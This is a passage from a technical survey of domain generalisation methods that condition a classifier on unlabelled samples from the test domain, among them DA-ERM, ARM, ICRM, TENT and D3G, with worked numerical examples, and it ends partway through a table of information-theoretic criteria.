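The kernel method also requires choosing suitable kernels. Deshmukh, Bansal and Rastogi (2018), in *Domain2Vec*, argue that this makes it weaker than neural networks on images and text. They replaced the kernels with a two-part network. One part takes a large batch of unlabelled inputs, often a whole domain, and outputs a vector. The other takes a smaller batch from the same domain and combines each input's features with that vector to predict its label.

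In the toy example used to test Domain2Vec, a domain's embedding has to capture its rotation angle. Points are spread evenly over a box two units wide and one unit high, with the origin in the middle of its bottom edge. Points in the right half are positive and those in the left half are negative. Each domain rotates the box and its labels about the origin by a different angle. The point (−0.5, 0.5) is negative in the unrotated domain but positive in a domain rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, because the original point (0.5, 0.5) lands there, so no single classifier can label it correctly in both domains. The unlabelled points reveal the angle because they show where the box lies. Domain2Vec reached 96% accuracy, compared with 73% for pooled training, and gave domains with similar angles similar vectors.

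### Training a network to recognise domains

DA-ERM, the method of Dubey and colleagues, also computes the vector with a neural network, but trains this network separately, before the classifier. This first stage uses the training images and their domain labels, but no class labels.

The procedure comes from few-shot classification, where a model recognises a new class from a few labelled examples. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) averages the features of each class's examples into a "prototype" and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest prototype. Dubey and colleagues do the same with domains instead of classes.

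Their embedding network $\Phi$ is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, already trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They add a final layer that outputs 1,024 numbers. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample $N_t$ training domains (four by default) and a batch of images from each.
2. Split each batch into a support set and a query set. Average the features of the support images to get a provisional prototype $c_d$ for each domain $d$.
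3. Compute the probability that each query image $x$ belongs to each of the sampled domains, using a softmax over negative squared distances:

$$p(d \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert \Phi(x) - c_d \rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\!\big(-\lVert \Phi(x) - c_{d'} \rVert^2\big)}$$

4. Change the weights of $\Phi$ to reduce the loss $-\log p(d \mid x)$, where $d$ is the domain that $x$ actually came from.

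For example, suppose there are two domains, and two features instead of 1,024. The prototypes are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and a query image has features (1.5, 0). The squared distances are 2.25 and 0.25, and the exponentials of their negatives are 0.105 and 0.779. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.88. If the image came from the second domain, the loss is 0.13, and the gradient moves the image's features only slightly. If it came from the first domain, the loss is 2.13, and a much larger gradient moves them towards (0, 0).

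Snell and colleagues give a reason to use the average as the prototype: the mean of a set of points has a smaller total squared distance to them than any other point. They also show that this way of scoring is a linear classifier in disguise. Expanding the square gives

$$-\lVert z - c_d \rVert^2 = -\lVert z \rVert^2 + 2\,c_d \cdot z - \lVert c_d \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every domain and cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms form a linear score with weights $2c_d$ and a constant $-\lVert c_d \rVert^2$. In the example, the second domain scores $4 \times 1.5 - 4 = 2$ and the first scores 0, which again gives 0.88. An ordinary domain classifier learns a separate set of weights for each training domain and keeps them. A prototypical network recomputes these weights from the support images at each step, so it trains on the same operation it later performs on a new domain.

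According to Dubey and colleagues, this training clusters each domain's images tightly around their prototype. Part of the reason is that each step computes the prototypes from a small random support set, so their positions vary. If they stayed exactly in place, scatter in the second feature would not increase the loss. A query at (1.5, 10) is far from both prototypes but would still get probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, because the extra distance is the same for both and cancels. But if the second prototype lands at (2, −1), that query's probability for the second domain drops to almost zero, while a query at (1.5, 0) still gets 0.73. Features with a lot of scatter often produce errors like this, so training reduces the scatter.

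### Training the classifier

Once $\Phi$ is trained, its weights stay fixed. Dubey and colleagues average its features over a sample of $n$ images from each training domain $i$, which gives the final domain prototype

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Phi(x_{ij})$$

and attach this vector to every labelled example from that domain. The training set then consists of triples $(x_{ij}, \mu_i, y_{ij})$.

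The classifier has its own ResNet-50, also starting from ImageNet weights, which turns an image into 1,024 features. Joining these to the 1,024 numbers of the prototype gives a vector of length 2,048. A small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units turns this vector into a score for each class. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all domains together, as in pooled training. It updates the classifier's ResNet-50 and the small network but keeps the prototypes fixed.

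The hidden layer matters because of what the prototype can do without it. With a single linear layer after the join, the score for each class would be

$$s_y(x, \mu) = a_y \cdot z(x) + b_y \cdot \mu + \text{constant}$$

where $z(x)$ are the image features. The prototype then adds the same amount to a class's score for every image in the domain. That is the right kind of correction when only label frequencies change, since Bayes' rule then shifts the log-probability of each class by a fixed amount, up to a term common to all classes. But it cannot change the order in which the model ranks inputs. If one reviewer means more by "fine" than by "decent" and another means the opposite, no fixed addition gets both right.

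A hidden layer can reverse the ranking. Let $m$ be a summary that is 0 in one domain and 1 in another, and let $x$ be a number between 0 and 10. Two hidden units are enough to compute

$$\max(0,\, x - 10m) - \max(0,\, x - 10(1 - m))$$

which equals $x$ when $m = 0$ and $-x$ when $m = 1$. In each domain, the summary switches one unit off and leaves the other on.

Dubey and colleagues also added an MMD or CORAL penalty to the hidden layer of DA-ERM. In these variants, DA-MMD and DA-CORAL, the network first adjusts the features using the prototype, and the penalty then applies to any differences that remain between domains. Since the class scores depend only on the penalised layer, the drawback of aligning domains with unequal label frequencies applies here too.

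The training settings depend on the size of the dataset. The five small benchmarks, including PACS, are image collections with four to six domains each. LT-ImageNet is an artificial dataset in which each domain has many images of some classes and few of the rest. Geo-YFCC contains photographs from 62 countries, each a separate domain.

| Setting | Small benchmarks | LT-ImageNet | Geo-YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|
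| Images per domain in each step of prototype training | 32 | 100 | 80 |
| Share of these in the support set | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Steps of prototype training | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Learning rate of the prototype network | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Images averaged into a final prototype | Up to 200 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Learning rate of the classifier | 0.00005 by default, then tuned | 0.005 | 0.04 |

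The classifier trains for five passes over LT-ImageNet and six over Geo-YFCC. On the small benchmarks, its settings come from a random search over the ranges in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite. The default of four domains per step cannot apply to benchmarks such as PACS, where holding out one domain leaves only three.

Snell and colleagues found that few-shot classification usually works best when training and testing use the same number of support examples. On the small benchmarks, however, DA-ERM trains with 16 support images per domain and then averages up to 200 to build each domain's embedding.

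### Predicting in a new domain

For a new domain, DA-ERM runs the context set through $\Phi$ and averages the resulting features. The classifier then receives this average along with each image. No weights change, and the system no longer needs $\Phi$ once it has computed the average, so each prediction takes about as much compute as with an ordinary classifier.

Continuing the example, suppose three unlabelled images from a new domain have features (1.2, 0.9), (1.5, 0.3) and (1.8, 0.6). Their average, (1.5, 0.6), is the new domain's prototype, and the classifier receives these two numbers with every image from that domain. DA-ERM does not use the softmax over domains at this stage. It does not match the new domain to the most similar training domain or replace the new prototype with the nearest old one.

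Dubey and colleagues draw the context set from the test images on the small benchmarks and from separate held-out images on the two large datasets. Using separate images, a clinic could, for example, compute its prototype from last month's scans and then classify today's scans one at a time.

The classifier receives a new prototype at test time, after training on few distinct prototypes. All images from the same training domain share one prototype, so with three training domains the classifier is trained on only three values of $\mu$. In the example, the training prototypes are (0, 0) and (2, 0). Their second coordinate is always zero, so the weights on that coordinate get zero gradient and stay close to their random initial values. At test time, these weights multiply the 0.6 in (1.5, 0.6), which adds noise to the classifier's output.

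The same happens in 1,024 dimensions. Three training prototypes span at most three directions, and 40 span at most 40. If a new domain's prototype lies mostly within those directions, the classifier can interpolate. Otherwise part of the classifier's input is meaningless. This is one reason to expect DA-ERM to work better with many training domains. Dubey and colleagues similarly explain its larger gain on DomainNet, which has the most domains of the small benchmarks, by arguing that more varied training data produce embeddings that cover the space of domains better.

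*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) introduces LADDER, a method that keeps a separate classifier for each training domain. It summarises the style of the unlabelled test samples, uses this summary only to find the nearest training domains, and predicts with a weighted combination of those domains' classifiers. This avoids giving an unfamiliar vector to a network. LADDER resembles the 2011 kernel method, where similarity between domains also sets the weights of a vote. The drawback is that the new domain has to resemble some of the training domains closely enough for their classifiers to be useful.

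### Expressivity and consistency

Dubey and colleagues require two properties of a domain embedding. The first is expressivity, which means that embeddings are close together for similar domains and far apart for very different ones. If $\Phi$ gave the same output for every image, all prototypes would be identical and DA-ERM would reduce to pooled training. The prototypical loss directly encourages separation because it is low only when images are closer to their own domain's prototype than to the others.

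The loss treats every pair of domains as different, so any closeness between prototypes has to come from similarities in the images. When two countries' photographs look alike, the network has trouble separating them, and their prototypes stay close. In a two-dimensional plot of the Geo-YFCC prototypes, countries from the same continent appear near one another, although the network had no information about continents.

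Consistency, the second property, means that the embedding depends little on which samples go into it or how many. For random samples, the typical error of an average is the standard deviation of the features divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a domain, the error is about 0.29 with three samples and 0.035 with 200. Fewer samples are therefore needed when clusters are tight. Dubey and colleagues support this with a bound on the error and with an experiment that varies the number of samples.

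The classifier is never exposed to this error in training, because DA-ERM computes each training prototype once, from a fixed sample, and reuses it. At test time, a prototype made from three images can differ considerably from one made from 200 images of the same domain. Recomputing the prototypes from new small samples during training would expose the classifier to this variation.

The embedding is also less consistent if it reflects the classes of the sampled images. Suppose the first three characters from a new writer are all sevens. Their average embedding should describe the writer's slant and pen, not the shape of a seven. The prototypical loss encourages this when all domains have the same mix of classes, because an image's class then gives no information about its domain, and sevens and fours from one writer must be embedded near the same prototype.

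When the mix of classes differs between domains, an image's class helps identify its domain. "Temple" is the most frequent category in Geo-YFCC's photographs from Cambodia but is rare in those from the United States, so a network that recognises temples can tell the two countries apart more easily. The prototype may then carry information about label frequencies that features with the same distribution in every domain cannot carry. This can help the classifier under label shift, but such a prototype needs more samples, because three photographs give a poor estimate of how common temples are.

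### Mixing domains when there are few

With only three training domains, the network does not have to learn much to separate them. It can distinguish photographs, cartoons and sketches by a few obvious properties, such as colour, and ignore everything else. Dubey and colleagues therefore create additional domains by a version of mixup, a technique that trains on weighted averages of examples. At each step of prototype training, they take batches from two domains $a$ and $b$ and average the images in pairs:

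$$\tilde x = r\,x_a + (1 - r)\,x_b, \qquad r \sim \text{Uniform}(0.2,\, 0.8)$$

All images in the mixed batch share the same $r$ and count as one new domain. For instance, mixing a photograph domain and a sketch domain with $r = 0.3$ gives images that are 30% photograph and 70% sketch. Each step creates as many synthetic domains as it has real ones. Keeping $r$ between 0.2 and 0.8 avoids mixtures that are almost identical to a real domain but carry a different domain label.

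Mixing trains the network to distinguish degrees of a property as well as its presence. But every synthetic domain is a blend of two real ones, so blending photographs with sketches does not produce anything like an X-ray. DA-ERM uses the mixed domains only to train $\Phi$. The classifier trains on the real domains and receives just one prototype for each.

### Finding domains by clustering

DA-ERM requires a domain label for each training example, as do CORAL, MMD and DANN. A company may have deleted these labels, for example to protect the privacy of the people who supplied the data. In *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization*, Thomas, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) adapted DA-ERM to data without domain labels by grouping the training images into clusters and treating each cluster as a domain.

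Images cluster most naturally by class, which makes it difficult to build an embedding of their domain. A network trained to recognise objects puts a photograph of a dog closer to a sketch of a dog than to a photograph of a house. Thomas and colleagues first train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for one pass over the data, then compute the principal components of its features, which are directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. They assume that the first few components mostly separate classes, the last ones are noise, and the ones in between carry information about domains, so they keep only the middle range.

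They checked this assumption on PACS by training small networks to predict the class and the domain from successive groups of 256 components. Skipping the first few components made classes much harder to predict, while domains became easier at first and then slightly harder. This supports discarding the leading components, but the middle range still contains some information about classes.

The k-means++ algorithm then divides the images into $K$ clusters. It chooses well-separated starting centres, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps. Each cluster's centre, or centroid, replaces the domain prototype, and the classifier receives it together with the image features. Because these features change during training, the method repeats the clustering after passes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Between clusterings, the centroids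 are fixed inputs and no gradient flows through them.

$K$ is a multiple of the number of classes. Thomas and colleagues used five clusters per class for their main results on the small benchmarks, so PACS, which has seven classes, gets 35 clusters from three training domains. These clusters are much finer than the original domains, and a cluster may represent something closer to "dark outlines on white" than to "sketch".

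Thomas and colleagues replaced DA-ERM's small network with a single linear layer because the hidden layer brought no notable improvement. For each class, the centroid can therefore only add the same amount to the score of every input in a cluster. The hidden layer may not have helped because these benchmarks contain few cases where the ranking of inputs has to change between clusters, or because the image network already handles those cases.

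*What's in a Latent?* (2025) uses separate pretrained models to extract features for classification and for clustering. The models tested for clustering include diffusion models, which generate images, and DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from images without labels. The classifier receives a transformed version of the cluster centroid.

At test time, both methods compute the clustering features of a single image, find the nearest centroid from training, and give that centroid to the classifier. They need no context set, so they can classify the first image from a new domain, and they fit the narrow definition of domain generalisation. The classifier also never receives an unfamiliar vector, because every centroid comes from training.

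However, the centroid contains no information beyond the image itself. With clustering, the same image always has the same nearest centroid and therefore the same prediction, whereas DA-ERM can give it different predictions in two domains because the other images from those domains differ. If one writer's "2" is identical to another writer's "a", clustering will misclassify at least one of them. Two characters from the same writer may also fall into different clusters, and the method cannot use the fact that they came from the same person.

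## Other ways to give a model unlabelled samples from the test domain

DA-ERM trains its classifier with one fixed prototype per domain, although a new domain's prototype may come from only a few images. Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which Zhang and colleagues proposed a year before DA-ERM, avoids this mismatch by adapting the model to a small unlabelled batch from one domain at every training step, then calculating the loss from the adapted model's predictions.

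### Adaptive risk minimisation

ARM has a prediction network $g$ with weights $\theta$, and an adaptation procedure $A$ with weights $\phi$. The procedure takes $\theta$ and $K$ unlabelled inputs and returns adapted weights $\theta'$. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a training domain at random and draw $K$ labelled examples from it.
2. Run $A$ on the $K$ inputs, without their labels, to get $\theta'$.
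3. Predict the labels of the same $K$ inputs with $\theta'$ and compute the loss.
4. Change both $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce that loss.

The objective is therefore

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_k, y_k) \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(y_k,\, g(x_k;\theta')\big)\right], \qquad \theta' = A(\theta, x_1, \dots, x_K;\, \phi)$$

At test time, the model repeats steps 2 and 3 on unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Zhang and colleagues used batches of $K = 50$ inputs and combined several in each step (two for FEMNIST).

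Few-shot methods that adapt on labelled examples have to compute the loss on different examples, or the model could memorise the labels. ARM adapts without labels, so it can use the same inputs for adaptation and for the loss.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with a handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a". A model trained with ARM misclassifies it as "2" when given two unlabelled characters from the same writer, but correctly classifies it as "a" when given 50 that include both 2s and a's.

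The framework does not specify $A$. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions.

### ARM-CML: a learned context vector

ARM-CML (CML stands for contextual meta-learning) is the closest of the three methods to using a domain embedding. A context network turns each input $x_k$ into a vector $c_k$, and the prediction network receives the average $c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k c_k$ along with each input. The weights of both networks stay fixed at test time, and only $c$ changes.

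The context $c$ has the same height and width as the input image. For a 28 × 28 image from FEMNIST, $c$ is another 28 × 28 array, which the model stacks on the image as a second channel. The prediction network can therefore use the context from its first layer, whereas DA-ERM adds the prototype only after a separate network has extracted the image's features.

The more important difference is the loss used to train the encoder. DA-ERM first trains its embedding network to tell domains apart, then freezes it. ARM-CML trains its context network and prediction network together on the label loss. Suppose two hospitals' scans differ clearly in a corner logo and more subtly in contrast, and only the contrast affects how to read them. The logo is enough to separate the hospitals, so DA-ERM's embedding network may encode little else. In ARM-CML, encoding contrast lowers the label loss, so training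 pushes the context network to encode it.

Joint training also has a drawback. If most inputs are easy to classify without context, the label loss gives the context network little training signal, whereas training it to separate domains always provides one.

ARM-CML also computes a new context from 50 examples at each step, which trains the prediction network to handle the variation between small samples. But this does not create new domains, so with three training domains the contexts still cluster around three points. A context from a very different domain is as unlike ARM-CML's training contexts as an unusual prototype is unlike DA-ERM's training prototypes.

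When inputs arrive one at a time, the model keeps a running average. After $t$ inputs, it updates the context with the new input $x$ and then classifies $x$:

$$c \leftarrow \frac{t}{t+1}\,c + \frac{1}{t+1}\,c_{\text{new}}$$

For the first input, the context is just that input's own vector. The model doesn't need to store earlier images, and after $K$ inputs its context is the same as if they had arrived together.

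Yan and Guo (2023), in *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, propose a method, CASA, that falls between DA-ERM and ARM-CML. They train an ordinary model on some of the training domains, freeze it, and insert a small module between its features and its classifier. The module learns from the label loss, on both the original domains and the remaining ones. For each feature $z_c$, it takes the feature's average $\mu_c$ over the current batch and computes

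$$z_c' = \gamma_c z_c + \beta_c, \qquad \gamma_c = a_1 z_c + a_2\mu_c + a_3, \quad \beta_c = a_4 z_c + a_5\mu_c + a_6$$

All features share the numbers $a_1$ to $a_6$, so the module has only six parameters. Yan and Guo repeat this for different splits of the training domains and average the resulting models' predictions. On large datasets, where six parameters may be too few, they suggest fine-tuning the classifier as well.

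### ARM-BN: normalisation statistics from the batch

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of activations by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

In ordinary training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch, which mixes all domains. At test time they are fixed averages from training. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, the layer normalises an activation of 7 to 5. Suppose a new scanner produces brighter images, for which the channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. An activation of 7 is then only one standard deviation above average, but the layer still normalises it to 5, an extreme value, instead of 1.

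ARM-BN instead draws each training batch from a single domain, and at test time the layers recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on the new domain's inputs. In the example, the 7 becomes 1. The adaptation has no weights of its own, and Zhang and colleagues note that it takes a one-line code change in a standard library.

ARM-BN uses information about the domain by removing it from the features. Yan and Guo point out that batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the features, while their own module gives the model that mean as information. ARM-BN is thus partly an invariant-feature method, since it gives each channel the same mean and variance in every domain. Matching these two numbers is a weaker constraint than matching whole distributions, so the lower bound on error that unequal label frequencies impose does not apply directly. The problem can still arise in extreme cases. If a batch contains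 only sevens, normalisation subtracts whatever the sevens have in common, including part of what identifies them as sevens.

### ARM-LL: a gradient step on a learned loss

ARM-LL (for learned loss) changes the weights of the prediction network itself. A small loss network takes the class scores for each input and outputs one number $v_k$. The adaptation is a single gradient step that reduces the length of the vector of these numbers:

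$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \lVert (v_1, \dots, v_K) \rVert_2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

For example, if a weight of 1 has a gradient of 2 on one writer's batch and −2 on another's, it becomes 0.8 for the first writer and 1.2 for the second.

The numbers $v_k$ have no fixed meaning. Step 4 of training differentiates through the gradient step, so it changes the loss network in the direction that would have made the adapted predictions more accurate. The learned loss needs no labels, but a gradient step on it tends to improve the predictions, at least in the training domains.

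### In-context risk minimisation

In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging discards too much information. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), gives the model the earlier unlabelled inputs individually. The name comes from in-context learning, in which large language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Those examples usually include answers, but ICRM's context contains only inputs.

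At each training step, ICRM picks a domain at random, draws $t$ labelled examples and arranges them in a sequence. The model predicts each label from the current input and the inputs before it, and training minimises the total loss:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} \ell\big(y_j,\; f(x_j;\, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})\big)$$

One sequence therefore trains the model on every context length from 0 to $t-1$. At test time, inputs arrive one by one, and each joins the context for the next. Gupta and colleagues allow up to 100 context inputs. They would prefer naturally ordered data, such as video frames, but existing datasets lack this order, so they build sequences from domain labels. The method assumes that test inputs come from one domain or from one that changes slowly.

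An ordinary image network first converts each input into features. These go to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 12 layers in the style of GPT-2. Its central operation is attention. To process an input $x$, the model computes a score $s(x, x_i)$ for each earlier input and forms a weighted average of the vectors $v(x_i)$ that represent them:

$$\sum_i w_i\, v(x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s(x, x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x, x_j)}}$$

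Attention still computes an average, but its weights depend on the input to classify. Suppose only one of 100 earlier characters helps classify the current one, and a feature equals 1 for that character and 0 for the rest. A plain average of the feature is 0.01. If attention gives the useful character a score of 5 and the others 0, its weight is about 0.60, and so is the weighted average. For another input, attention can give more weight to a different character from the same context, whereas a fixed average gives every input the same summary.

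Gupta and colleagues formalize this argument. Suppose the inputs are numbers and the task is to compute the share of the context that is larger than $x$. For $x = 4$, the answer is 2/3 in the context (2, 5, 9) and 1 in the context (5, 5, 6). Both contexts have the same mean, so a model given only $x$ and the mean cannot be right in both. Adding the average of the squares would separate these two contexts, but other pairs would still share both averages. In general, if a smooth feature map has fewer outputs than the context has numbers, two different contexts will have the same average features, and their answers will differ for some $x$. The embedding therefore has to grow with the context. One attention layer can approximate the function with a few parameters, because it can compute $x_i - x$ for each $i$ and pass the result through a steep S-shaped curve that is near 1 for positive values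 and near 0 for negative ones.

The argument shows that a fixed-length average cannot represent every function of the context exactly, but a classifier may not need it to. If only a writer's slant matters, an average over 50 characters measures it well, probably with less noise than a few selected characters would. The construction also replaces the exponential weights of a standard transformer with the S-shaped curve.

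Gupta and colleagues show attention weights for individual test images as evidence that trained models select among images. For one handwritten character, part of the network puts most weight on characters with at least two curved strokes and little on a partial circle. These are single examples, and high weight on an image does not prove that the image changed the prediction.

A model may also need several layers to use unlabelled context. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) studies prompts in which only some examples have labels. A single layer of linear attention can match the best method for fully labelled prompts but gains nothing from unlabelled examples, while deeper networks can use them and approach the best possible classifier. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) also mixes labelled and unlabelled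 examples, and has the model label all the unlabelled ones jointly. ICRM's context has no labels, so ICRM has to learn the classes during training.

*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes in-context learning in the terms of the 2011 work on marginal transfer learning. In this description, a fixed model maps the distribution of the context to a prediction function, then applies that function to the query.

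The first input in each ICRM sequence has no context, so its loss is the same as in pooled training. Gupta and colleagues prove that an ideal ICRM model without context makes the same predictions as the ideal pooled model. A real ICRM network shares its weights across all positions, so its predictions without context can differ from those of a pooled model.

### Adapting a model after ordinary training

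ARM and ICRM both need domain labels and a special training procedure. Other methods adapt a model that someone else has already trained in the usual way. The simplest is to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics on test inputs, as ARM-BN does, but without training on single-domain batches. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the training statistics $\mu_s, \sigma_s^2$ with statistics $\mu_t, \sigma_t^2$ from $n$ test images:

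$$\bar\mu = \frac{N\mu_s + n\mu_t}{N+n}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{N\sigma_s^2 + n\sigma_t^2}{N+n}$$

The training statistics count as much as $N$ images would. In the scanner example, with $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, the mean is 3 and the variance is 2. The activation of 7 then becomes 2.8, which is between the values of 5 without adaptation and 1 with full adaptation.

They tested a standard ResNet-50 on images with blur, noise and other corruptions, using a score that expresses its errors as a percentage of an older network's. Adapting on all test images lowered the score from 76.7 to 62.2, and adapting on a single image lowered it to 71.4. Without the training statistics ($N = 0$), adaptation needed about eight images to do better than no adaptation. The gain also depended on the original training. Adaptation lowered the score by 9.9 points for a larger network trained only on ImageNet, but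 made almost no difference for the same network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

TENT, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, recomputes the statistics and also adjusts each normalisation layer's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's weights. It changes them to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, so TENT makes the model more confident. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often correct. By default, the model classifies a batch before the gradient step, so each step benefits only later batches.

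With a single prediction, the easiest way to reduce entropy is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using one set of scales and shifts for a whole batch. In image segmentation, a model labels every pixel, so one image provides many predictions, and TENT worked on single images.

Adapting a model using its own confidence works poorly when most of its predictions are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a model on photographs of house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits, and TENT cut the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass over the test data. With the two datasets swapped, TENT raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also gave no improvement on two test sets that other researchers made by repeating the original data collection for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

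Later methods try to limit such damage. Xiao and Snoek report that EATA came from the finding that adapting on high-entropy inputs can hurt performance. EATA therefore updates the model only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). MEMO creates several altered copies of an image and minimises the entropy of the average prediction, so it has several predictions to work with even for a single image.

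TENT and ARM-LL both take gradient steps on a loss that needs no labels, but only ARM-LL trains that loss to improve accuracy in different domains. If an ordinary model gives "2" a probability of 0.6 for the character that could be a "2" or an "a", reducing the entropy of this prediction, as TENT does, pushes it towards "2" for every writer. The writer's other characters also affect the shared scales and shifts, but the model was not trained to use those characters to resolve the ambiguity.

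### D3G: weighting domain-specific predictors by metadata

A model can also adapt to a domain without any samples from it, if it has a description. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, give each training domain its own final layer, or head, on top of shared features. Their method, D3G, predicts in a new domain $t$ with a weighted average of the heads' outputs $f^{(d)}(x)$:

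$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\, f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}$$

The weight $a_{dt}$ measures how similar domains $d$ and $t$ are according to their metadata, such as the distance between two countries. For example, two training countries might have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to a new one, and their heads might predict probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that a satellite image shows farmland. The prediction is then the weighted average, $(0.72 + 0.06)/1.2 = 0.65$. Since distance may be a poor measure of similarity for some tasks, D3G combines this fixed similarity with one that a small network learns from the metadata.

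D3G trains each head on its own domain. To prepare for new domains, it also predicts every training example with the other domains' heads, weighted by similarity, and penalises the error. Yao and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.6% over the best earlier method, even though they also gave the competing methods the metadata as input features.

LADDER also weights the classifiers of similar training domains, but measures similarity from unlabelled samples. Metadata can separate domains with identical input distributions, which unlabelled samples cannot. However, D3G assumes that domains with similar metadata need similar predictors, and that the new domain is close to some of the training domains. A new handwriting customer may also have no useful metadata.

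### How the methods compare

In the table, "one sample" means a single unlabelled input from the new domain. For the ARM methods, this can be the input being classified.

| Method | Computed from the samples | Do learned weights change at test time? | With one sample | With none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-ERM | Average of features trained to separate domains | No | Noisy prototype | No prototype to give the classifier |
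| ARM-CML | Average of features trained on the label loss | No | Context from one input | Uses the input itself as the sample |
| ARM-BN | Mean and variance of each channel | No | Statistics from one image | Uses the input itself as the sample |
| ARM-LL | Gradient of a learned loss | Yes | Gradient step on one prediction | Uses the input itself as the sample |
| ICRM | Attention weights, separately for each input | No | Attends to that sample | Pooled-training prediction, in the ideal case |
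| Batch-normalisation adaptation | Mean and variance of each channel | No | Can help if blended with training statistics | Original model |
| TENT | Mean and variance, and gradient of the entropy | Yes, under 1% of them | Tends to reinforce the current prediction | Original model |
| D3G | Nothing; uses metadata | No | Same as with none | Works normally |

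## Theory: when unlabelled samples can improve a prediction

Suppose the handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a" is drawn by two types of writer, who are equally common and draw it equally often. It is an "a" with probability 0.9 when a type A writer draws it, and 0.1 when a type B writer does. A classifier that is given only the character should assign each reading a probability of 0.5, so it is right half the time whichever it predicts. This applies to pooled training and to every invariant-feature method, because features computed from the character cannot contain more information about the label than the character itself. A classifier that is also given the writer's type can predict "a" for type A and "2" for type B, and is right 90% of the time.

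Unlabelled samples usually give a result between these two. If the writer's other characters identify the type correctly 80% of the time, a classifier that relies on them is right with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

If the samples identify the type with probability $q$, accuracy is $0.1 + 0.8q$. It rises from 0.5 when the samples identify the type half the time to 0.9 when they always do. More samples cannot raise it above 0.9, because type A writers use the shape for a "2" one time in ten.

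### Inputs must carry information about the labelling rule

This calculation assumes that a writer's other characters are evidence of how that writer uses the ambiguous shape. If they instead showed perfectly whether the writer slants, but slanting and upright writers were equally likely to be type A, accuracy would stay at 0.5 even though the samples identify a real property of the domain.

Blanchard and colleagues describe the general case by splitting the choice of a domain into two steps. Chance first picks an input distribution $P_X$, and then a labelling rule $P(y \mid x)$ from the rules that can accompany $P_X$. With unlimited unlabelled samples, a model knows $P_X$ exactly. Its best estimate of the probability of label 1 is then an average over those rules:

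$$\eta(P_X, x) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y = 1 \mid x) \,\big|\, P_X\big]$$

If the labelling rule is drawn at random, independently of $P_X$, this average depends on $x$ but not on $P_X$. Pooled training can therefore already learn it, and the unlabelled samples cannot help.

At the other extreme, $P_X$ completely determines the labelling rule. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, in this case, the best predictor based on $P_X$ and $x$ does as well in almost every new domain as the best classifier for that domain, without using any labels from it. They point out that their cytometry application implicitly assumes that $P_X$ determines the labels, since the pathologist works from the same distribution.

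An artificial problem meets the condition exactly. In each domain, the inputs evenly cover an ellipse whose long axis lies at a random angle between 45° and 135°. Points to the left of the axis belong to one class and points to the right to the other. The unlabelled points therefore reveal the axis and, with it, every label. But all the ellipses have the same centre, so the plain average of the inputs is useless as a domain embedding. The embedding has to include at least second-order features, such as squares and products of the coordinates.

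The example also depends on the limited range of angles. If the ellipse could turn through a full circle and its labels turned with it, half a turn would leave the inputs unchanged but swap all the labels. The two cases would be impossible to tell apart from unlabelled points, however many there were.

### Three criteria for a gain

Müller and colleagues state the requirements in terms of mutual information. $I(A; B \mid C)$ measures how much learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$, on average, for someone who already knows $C$. It is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ its label, $D$ its domain and $S$ the context set. The last column of the table gives the values for the ambiguous character when the samples identify the writer's type 80% of the time.

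| Criterion | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
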